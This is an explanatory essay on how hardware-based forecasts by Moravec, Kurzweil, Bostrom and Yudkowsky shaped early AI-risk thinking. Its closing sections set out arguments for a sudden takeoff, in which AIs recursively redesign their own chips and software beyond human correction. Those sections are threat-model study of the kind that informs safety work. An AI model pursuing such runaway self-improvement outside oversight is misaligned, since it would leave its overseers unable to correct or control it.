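# How forecasts based on computing power shaped early AI alignment work, and what they missed

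## How did Moravec and Kurzweil turn computer speed into a date for human-level AI?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. How urgent this work looks depends partly on when machines are expected to become as capable as people, since much of it can wait if that is centuries away. From the 1970s on, the roboticist Hans Moravec, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict the date by comparing the speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's processing power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought a similar argument to a much larger public, and some of the first writers on AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used Moravec's numbers.

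Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs or can perform. Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 1 MIPS is 10^6 operations per second. Researchers now usually count in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as the multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count measures a total amount of calculation rather than a speed. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months, according to Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). People often also use the name for the longer fall in the price of computing. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated that longer fall, plotting how much calculation a thousand dollars would buy from about 1900 onwards.

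### The retina calculation

To put a number on the brain, Moravec looked for a piece of it whose work a computer program could already do. He settled on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and motion before passing signals down the optic nerve. Robot vision programs do much the same job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an excerpt from his book *Robot*, gave the arithmetic. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying signals from one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. So:

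1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second

The multiplication by 100,000 is the less certain step, because it is right only if the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina does. Moravec knew this was a guess. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that most of the brain remains mysterious, but added that its neurons all seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

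The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, was not persuaded. The retina is a flat, highly optimised and repetitive structure, Sandberg pointed out, while the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more per unit of tissue. Sandberg's own rough count of signals passing between groups of cortical neurons came to 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also thought Moravec should scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina. (Sandberg took this to mean that Moravec's estimate was too small. A smaller multiplier gives a smaller answer, so the correction runs the other way, to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.)

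Moravec defended scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by volume rather than by number of neurons. He argued that two small neurons need about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize the computation in each unit of volume, however many cells it contains. He conceded that the retina might do more computation per unit of volume than ordinary brain tissue, because vision matters so much, or less, because a retina has to be thin and transparent.

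Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS also depends on an assumption about software. Divided among the brain's 100 billion neurons, it allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. The figure assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together, and someone would have to write those programs or find another way to get them.

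In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and Moravec calculated that an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each. That made Deep Blue worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one thirtieth of his estimate for a human. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so he counted the match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, or a tenth of it, a different fraction would have sounded just as plausible.

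Moravec's method could tolerate large errors because of exponential growth. By the late 1990s he thought computer performance was doubling every year. At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by a little over three years, and Sandberg's hundredfold difference moves it by less than seven. This tolerance is a large part of the method's appeal, but it applies only to the date when the hardware arrives.

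### How the dates moved, 1974 to 1998

The 1998 calculation was the last of a series. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, went back over his estimates in order:

| When | Basis of the brain estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s, written up in 1974 | Switching operations in brain and circuits | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
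| End of the 1970s | As before | As before | One supercomputer, with effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | Retina, scaling by neuron count | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | Retina, scaling by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The expected date slipped by more than forty years in this period. The estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which explains perhaps a decade of that, depending on how quickly computer speed doubles. Most of the rest came from Moravec's falling expectations of funding. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. He had given up on that by the end of the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s he doubted that AI would get even one supercomputer of its own. From then on he asked when a machine that ordinary researchers could afford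 would be fast enough, so his later dates depended on research budgets as much as on chips.

Moravec concluded from the history of his own field that AI improves at about the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, by his count, computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, blamed funding. Laboratories that had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s were using $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, and the smaller budget per machine offset the gain in speed. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

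Moravec's change from neuron count to volume raised his estimate tenfold, from 10^13 to 10^14. To get 10^13 from the retina's billion operations, he had to treat the brain as 10,000 times the retina. But the neuron numbers he used in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the estimate 10^12. The choice of what to scale by can therefore change the answer a hundredfold, from 10^12 to 10^14, with the same retina measurement.

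In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to match them by 2030. The heading over that discussion gives 40 years for human equivalence, which implies 2028, and the description of the book that the Social Science Research Council carries gives the same figure. In 2004 he recalled a $10,000 machine instead of a $1,000 one, but the same decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in which Moravec announces that "in 2010 or thereabouts, we shall achieve strong AI". But the book's date of 2010 was for supercomputer hardware, which arrived earlier than Moravec predicted.

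Moravec thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1998 he wrote that supercomputers were already close to the brain's power, but that nobody would use them to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". One can dispute his economics, since a laboratory with a large budget and a strong belief in AI would be an obvious counterexample. But his forecast did not assume, as Yudkowsky's reading does, that AI would appear as soon as any machine anywhere was fast enough.

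Moravec also expected human-level intelligence to arrive later than the hardware for it. In his 1998 paper, he predicted that cheap machines would have the hardware in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for a general audience, he expected robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard by 2010, and a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

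Kurzweil started from a general theory of technology, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts resources, so the exponential growth rate itself increases. Each particular technology follows an S-shaped curve until its growth levels off, and then another takes over. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits, the technology behind Moore's law, as the fifth in computing, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950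 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the law into equations. Let V be the computing speed a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets N, the resources that society spends on computation, grow exponentially as well, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to N times V. The solution is now an exponential inside an exponential:

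W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

Kurzweil's algebra is sound, but its result is already built into his assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing speed. That assumption is an empirical claim, and he offers little evidence for it besides the fit to the historical curve, which other mechanisms could also produce.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he collected estimates based on brain regions whose function engineers had reproduced, including Moravec's estimate for the retina. These ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, and he adopted 10^16 to be cautious. A simulation of individual neurons and connections would need about 10^19, but he thought that might be needed only to copy a particular person's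 mind.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that 10^16 calculations per second would cost about $1,000 by 2020. The book's appendix gives 2023, while the earlier date assumes additional computing power from sources such as specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet. He expected human-level AI later than either date. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he said the software would take until around 2030. The 2005 book predicts that both the hardware and the software will be ready by the end of the 2020s, and that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, the machine must hold a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's.

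Kurzweil's other famous date, 2045, is for the Singularity, which he describes as a change in human capability so fast that unaided people could not follow it. He ties the date to a prediction that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and found that it rests largely on extrapolating hardware, together with a guess at how much computation would disrupt society. The 2045 date is therefore mostly a claim about how much computing there will be, whereas 2029 is a claim about what a machine can do. Kurzweil has kept both dates, and Penguin, the publisher of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still advertises AI beyond human level by the end of this decade and the Singularity by 2045.

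Moravec and Kurzweil reached similar conclusions about hardware but differed on where the software would come from. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's methods from working models of its regions. Brain scanners, like computers, were improving exponentially, and he thought it conservative to expect models of every region by the mid-2020s. Moravec expected companies to develop the software by trial and error, building robots that sold and then improving them, in an order that roughly retraced the evolution of animal brains. He saw little use in copying the brain closely, writing that it is stuck with very slow components and that fast serial processors allow better solutions.

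### McCarthy's objection

By contrast, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked ideas. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

McCarthy gave his reasons in a short set of notes on an early essay by his student Moravec. In that essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) calculated that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer fell short of the human visual system by a factor of 1.6 million, and argued that this gap explained AI's disappointing progress. He thought electronics could close the gap within a decade. He compared AI with flight, writing that "[w]ith enough power anything will fly" and that refining an aircraft is easy once the engine is strong enough to get something off the ground.

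In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that more computing power was either necessary or sufficient for human-level AI. He thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He also thought that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He called it simply false that researchers already had brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

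He backed this up with a test. A slow computer can run any program a fast one can, given enough memory and time. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 should be able to process one large image completely in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and the newer KL-10 in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force solved vision, he should be able to show it working on a single picture.

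This is a good objection, and it shows what the two men disagreed about. McCarthy's test leaves aside the fact that a fast computer lets a robot see in real time. Speed also lets a researcher try many ideas. Moravec argued in his 1976 essay that with more power, people could compare impractical schemes by experiment, and the results would suggest improvements. When each image takes two days to process, hardly anyone can learn from failure. So Moravec thought compute was needed to find the program as well as to run it. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

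### Necessary, sufficient, soon

Discussions of these forecasts often merge three claims: that human-level AI needs hardware about as powerful as the brain, that such hardware is enough, and that the software will follow within a few years of the hardware.

McCarthy denied that human-level AI needs brain-scale hardware, and Yudkowsky does too, from a very different starting point. In the 2021 dialogue, he argues that a designer who understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs, because chips can run long chains of steps that neurons are too slow for, and because evolution's designs are inefficient. If that is right, human-level AI could in principle have come before any of Moravec's hardware dates. Moravec's reply to McCarthy's version was that the founders of AI had tried to copy "the conscious surface of human thought"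 and missed the unconscious part, which he thought needs trillions of operations per second and a lot of stored knowledge.

Hardly anyone has defended the idea that hardware is enough for human-level AI. The slogan about flying comes closest. Kurzweil rejects the idea, calling the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Yudkowsky's dialogue explains that this undermines a precise forecast, because the date depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge of AI advances, and how much compute a given level of knowledge requires. Moravec's graph shows only the available compute.

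Both forecasts also depend on the claim that software will follow soon after hardware. Moravec's evidence was that performance in chess, character reading and speech recognition had kept pace with hardware. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they looked limited by processor speed, and had worked instead on problems where the difficulty was how much knowledge a program needed. Progress on the avoided problems is therefore weak evidence about the rest. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power sets the pace, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for those who remain.

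Moravec built a small model of the trade-off between researchers and hardware. It starts with a thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer whose power doubles every year at constant cost, so each computer reaches 10^8 MIPS in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and spending the savings on hardware moves the date to year 19, and keeping only ten moves it to year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not make the necessary discoveries in time, because many advances depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still called computer power the pacing factor under the conditions of the time. His model also depends on the number of trials the software requires, however, and he had no measurement of that. The closest he came was an upper limit of 10^18 survival experiments in all of biological evolution, and he remarked that engineers had already covered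 much of the same ground. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials needed and the cost of each.

The retina calculation gives a date when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI. To get a date for the AI itself, Moravec and Kurzweil added a delay for software, which they estimated from trends and analogies.

### How developers make a model today

Developers now build large AI models in stages, starting with a neural network, which is in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, computer code and other data. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve similar guesses in future. The pretrained network can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

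In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This stage shapes how the model behaves and how well it reasons. At release, the developer decides who may use the model, with which safeguards, and whether it can browse the web, run programs or spend money. Each time someone uses the model, it takes more compute.

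Moravec's 10^14 operations per second is the speed needed to run a finished mind, not the total computation needed to train one. A machine running at that speed for thirty years would perform about 10^23 operations, but the retina calculation doesn't establish that training should take thirty years or what the machine should learn from. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions written partly by an AI model, raises this mismatch. The forecasts estimated the compute needed to run a brain-equivalent machine, whereas developers now often use enormous amounts of compute for training so that running the model takes little.

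Moravec foresaw that robots would be trained on different computers from the ones they ran on. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* describes large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would work through big training sets under careful human supervision and copy the results into many robots. Moravec did not estimate the size of those training sets or the labour of supervising them, and he did not factor either into his date.

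## How did their forecasts reach the first writers on AI risk?

Nick Bostrom used Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed to forecast when machines would become far more intelligent than people. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out a case that such machines would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. He wrote the paper in 1997 and checked its forecast against events in four postscripts, the last in 2008.

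### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom used two estimates of the brain. The lower one was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. For the higher one he counted the signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He treated each bit as one operation and rounded the total to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise.

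The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. To match Moravec's figure, supercomputers had to become 67 times as fast. Since log₂ 67 is about 6.1, they were six doublings away. Computer speed had recently been doubling every 12 months, but the usual statement of Moore's law was 18, so Bostrom gave a date for each:

| Estimate of the brain | Increase in speed needed | Doublings | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if every 18 months |
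|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina estimate, 10^14 | 67 times | 6.1 | 2004 | 2008 |
| Synapse count, 2.5 × 10^17 | 170,000 times | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

These dates are Bostrom's own, and they are approximate. Six doublings at 18 months each end in early 2007, a year before the 2008 he gives. His dates for the synapse count fit the unrounded total, while the rounded figure of 10^17 would give 2014 and 2022. As with Moravec's forecasts, exponential growth meant that even a large change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moved the dates by relatively few years. Bostrom's two estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, but their dates differ by only 11 to 16 years.

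Moravec had predicted that a $1,000 machine would match the brain in the 2020s. Bostrom used Moravec's figure of 10^14 but applied it to the world's best supercomputers, which would reach it almost twenty years earlier. He then allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines, so on the lower estimate they might have had to wait until 2018.

He also trusted the trend less than Kurzweil did. He doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and both dates for the synapse count fall after that.

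Bostrom defended Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain, which Sandberg had criticised. He reasoned that edge detection is a low-level task, so evolution has presumably optimised it more than it has optimised higher thought. He therefore expected the cortex to contain at least as much redundancy as the retina, which would make Moravec's estimate too high, if anything. Sandberg thought the estimate was too low, and neither had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

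Bostrom himself noticed a more awkward problem with the lower estimate. Moravec's figure relies on efficient programs that each do the work of about a thousand neurons. If engineers can't write those programs until they have built a whole brain, the programs will reduce the computing power needed only after human-level AI exists. The first such AI would then need hardware nearer the higher estimate, and the dates of 2004 and 2008 would no longer apply.

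### A guess about software, and four postscripts

For the software, Bostrom proposed using neuroscience to find out how the brain learns and how it is wired at birth, then building a neural network on the same principles. The network would learn as a child does, from people and from what it saw and heard through cameras and microphones. He argued that engineers would not need to copy much of the inborn wiring, because the cortex is flexible. When experimenters sent visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can process Braille read by touch.

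Bostrom reasoned that if a handful of learning rules account for most of what the brain does, neuroscientists might know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He called this "a wild guess" and based it mainly on the progress of computational neuroscience, which had hardly existed fifteen years earlier.

Bostrom did not expect backpropagation, the standard training method of the time, to be enough. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose steeply with size. Developers still use backpropagation for today's vastly larger models, and they can do so in large part because computers are faster. Bostrom underrated what more compute would do for this existing algorithm.

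Bostrom also adopted Moravec's explanation of AI's disappointing record. He quoted at length Moravec's account of how AI programs were stuck for decades at 1 MIPS, the power of an insect brain. The passage also appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec 1998). Bostrom concluded that AI "couldn't possibly have succeeded at that stage" and that the cause of its failure would soon be gone. This goes further than the evidence, because a lack of ideas may also have been enough to prevent success, as McCarthy believed, and faster computers would not supply the ideas.

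Bostrom tested part of the forecast in the postscripts. In August 2000 he found that hardware was slightly ahead of schedule. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's figure within the predicted period. In the same postscript Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He also described Blue Brain, a new project to simulate a small column of cortex in great detail. At that level of detail, a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a hundred times his own upper bound.

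In March 2008 Bostrom added that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, but he still thought people should take the possibility seriously.

Bostrom's discussion of danger in the paper is short and does not depend on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He called it contentious whether anyone could design a superintelligence's motives to guarantee that it would obey people, or at least not harm them. He thought people would probably build one even without such a guarantee. Moravec's estimate made this problem look decades rather than centuries away.

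### Yudkowsky's early dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first forecasts were also based on computer speed, though the link to Moravec is weaker. He took the idea of the Singularity from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In November 1996 he told the Extropians, a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, that he had first come across the idea in Vinge's postscript to a short story. A list member calling himself Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted the remark in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. In his 1993 essay, reprinted by The Decoder as *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware matched the brain.

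Yudkowsky was 17 when he published his essay "Staring into the Singularity". In his announcement, he offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). Ten days later, he summarised the argument in a letter to someone *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. He estimated that the brain performed 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day 10^12, and he predicted the Singularity for about 2025 (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*).

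A factor of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings, which would take 25 years at 18 months each, until late 2021. Yudkowsky then added three years because he assumed that once computers matched human researchers, they would improve themselves ever faster. In the same letter, he called the arguments "actually totally implausible" because he thought they were too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another.

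The method in Yudkowsky's letter looks like Moravec's, but the letter does not mention Moravec, and its figure of 10^17 is well above his estimates of the brain, 10^13 and 10^14. The figure matches Bostrom's rounded synapse count, which Bostrom had not yet published. The letter is evidence only of a resemblance to Moravec's work, whereas Bostrom cited Moravec, quoted him and calculated with his number.

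Other members of the list immediately disputed the argument. When Yudkowsky put a version of it to Robin Hanson, Hanson replied in *Re: extropians-digest* (1996) that "[c]omputer power does not equal smartness". Leitl, in *Re: extropians-digest* (1996), denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, pointing out that machines were hardly getting faster at moving data in and out of memory.

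Within two years Yudkowsky had largely given up this use of Moore's law. In *Re: Singularity*, another reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he had meant the passage in his essay as an illustration of explosive growth, not a technical argument. He now thought that with hardware equal to the brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. With substantially less hardware, it might take ten. On this view, hardware equal to the brain would save a few years of work but was not required.

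Yudkowsky did not claim to know how much hardware was enough. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he considered a "seed AI", a program that starts below human level and improves its own code. It might need a hundred times the brain's computing power if its programmers worked clumsily, but if they worked more efficiently than the process that wires up a brain, it might have human-equivalent ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power. With a range that wide, an estimate of the brain's computing power does little to narrow down the date. He still went on giving dates. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* quotes his 1999 view that 2020 was the most realistic estimate for when a seed AI would far surpass people.

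Few people were involved, and many of them read one another's work. Hanson and Sandberg both commented on Moravec's 1998 paper and on drafts of Bostrom's. *Singularity Analysis* was partly a reply to Bostrom, Hanson and Vinge. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec took up Vinge's idea and modelled what would happen to Moore's law if computers did all the research themselves. Because these writers exchanged ideas so often, a similarity between two of their arguments is poor evidence that one writer got the argument from the other.

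### The Singularity Institute

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building superhuman AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, would lead to a war that could wipe out humanity, and 2010 was his guess at the deadline for building AI first. He did not derive these dates from a hardware curve or consider them the most likely.

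Hardware was one of several things Yudkowsky's plan required. He expected to run the final program on rented supercomputers, but he rejected the idea that AI needs only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought it would take more original programming than any single project could afford. He therefore wanted volunteers to write the core as open-source software, and companies to develop it further because the software would make programming cheaper. A non-profit institute would coordinate the effort.

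Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated mission was to "[c]reate a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source plan because he came to think that a small private team could write a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed. Between 2000 and 2003 he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and by 2007 the institute's mission statement included "safe, stable" AI and support for research on it.

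The first organisation in the field saw its work as very urgent, but the reason given in its founding plan was a race against nanotechnology. Even if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had been wrong by a factor of a thousand, the argument for hurrying would have been largely unchanged.

The plan was to raise money first from private foundations and later from Silicon Valley millionaires, and the second group did give. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, joined the institute's board of advisers and remained an important funder until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to match up to $125,000 in 2010–11. These gifts are weak evidence that hardware forecasts were influential, since both men began giving years after Yudkowsky had stopped basing his case on such forecasts.

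In its publicity, the institute used the word "singularity", which Kurzweil had made famous with his 2005 book. It ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. When the journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. The conversation went badly, as Horgan later admitted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the event had always been off-topic. Weeks later the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

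### The break with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky had already challenged Kurzweil in person at a talk in about 2004, as he recalls in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He asked why Moore's law should stay on the same track for thirty years after machines reached human level. He argued that machines thinking thousands of times faster than people would surely do computer research faster too. Kurzweil replied that this faster research was what would keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky thought this reply treated the graph as the cause of progress, when the cause was people thinking at human speed.

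Others objected to Kurzweil's optimism more than to his curves. Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, called *The Singularity Is Near* a good book. But in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) complained that Kurzweil described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail but dealt inadequately with those from AI. This criticism does not depend on rejecting any of Kurzweil's dates.

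Yudkowsky set out his own disagreement in "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay published on the institute's blog in September 2007 (MIRI, 2007). He placed Kurzweil in a school he called accelerating change, which in its strong form claims that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. He placed Vinge in the event horizon school, which holds that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. He put himself with the statistician I. J. Good in a school he called the intelligence explosion, which holds that minds that can improve intelligence will use the gain to improve it again. He thought the moderate versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is assuming that smarter machines will not change the pace of progress.

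The argument for an intelligence explosion requires some machine to become good enough at AI research, but it doesn't depend on when that happens. Yudkowsky could therefore stop using computing power to date the danger and still believe in it. When Horgan asked how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, he began, "I don't think you can time AI with Moore's Law." He said that AI was a software problem, and that nobody could know whether it was near or far away because nobody had a graph of progress towards self-improving software. He also did not expect the first strong AI to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience, the route to the software that Kurzweil, and Bostrom in 1997, had proposed.

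Yudkowsky still gave hardware a place in his account of risk. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, he shifted from asking how much computing power AI requires to asking how much its builders need to understand. Better hardware means they can understand less, because brute force can substitute for insight, as it did in evolution. But he saw no reason why better hardware should make an AI easier to align. Moore's law therefore increases the danger every year, even though it can't be used to predict the year AI will arrive.

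By the same reasoning, a hardware forecast can be too late as well as too early. A technology blogger, citing Yudkowsky, wrote in *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) that existing machines might already be able to support superhuman intelligence with the right breakthroughs in software. By 2012 the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, and his colleague Anna Salamon were arguing for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law would continue.

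In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky counts his own teenage forecasts among the method's failures and tries to show that comparisons with biology are no use for predicting when AI will arrive. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, a machine will differ from a brain as much in how it uses calculations as in how it uses energy, so matching the brain's calculations is no better a guide.

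This goes too far, because available computing power limits which programs anyone can run or test, in a way that wattage alone does not. A computer a million times slower than the brain is therefore some reason to expect a wait. Yudkowsky's own 2008 argument that more computing power reduces the understanding required also implies this. His analogy works better against the inference that once a supercomputer matches the brain, an AI will soon do so too, which Bostrom had already questioned in his 2005 postscript.

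## Why did cheap hardware seem to imply a sudden takeoff?

Yudkowsky stopped using Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, but he still expected very rapid change once it arrived. Writers on AI risk call this change takeoff, the move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. If takeoff lasts decades, people can correct the faults of one generation of AI before they build the next, but if it lasts days, they will have only the safety methods they had already worked out.

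There were three separate arguments for a sudden takeoff. AIs might speed up the design of the chips they run on, find a large stock of spare computers already available, or improve their own software without new hardware.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky made the argument from speed in "Staring into the Singularity", in a passage that the blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total time is:

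2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into four years. If the first doubling takes 18 months, they fit into three years, which is probably where the three extra years in Yudkowsky's 1996 letter came from.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, turned the argument into an equation. Let t be calendar time and y the amount of time the researchers have experienced. Computing speed s grows exponentially with their work, so s = e^y. If the researchers themselves run on the chips, they also experience time at the rate s, which gives:

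dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches the constant C, y goes to infinity. Yudkowsky did not think this would literally happen, since physics limits how fast anything can compute.

The result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of researchers' time, and on nothing else slowing the work down. To meet these conditions, Yudkowsky had to imagine the entire economy running on the chips, with robotic hands and sensors that sped up too. A small change to these assumptions removes the infinity. If one of the original two years is spent on thinking and the other on building a factory, which takes a year however fast the designers think, the doublings take 24 months, 18, 15 and so on, approaching 12. Progress then approaches twice its original speed but never exceeds it.

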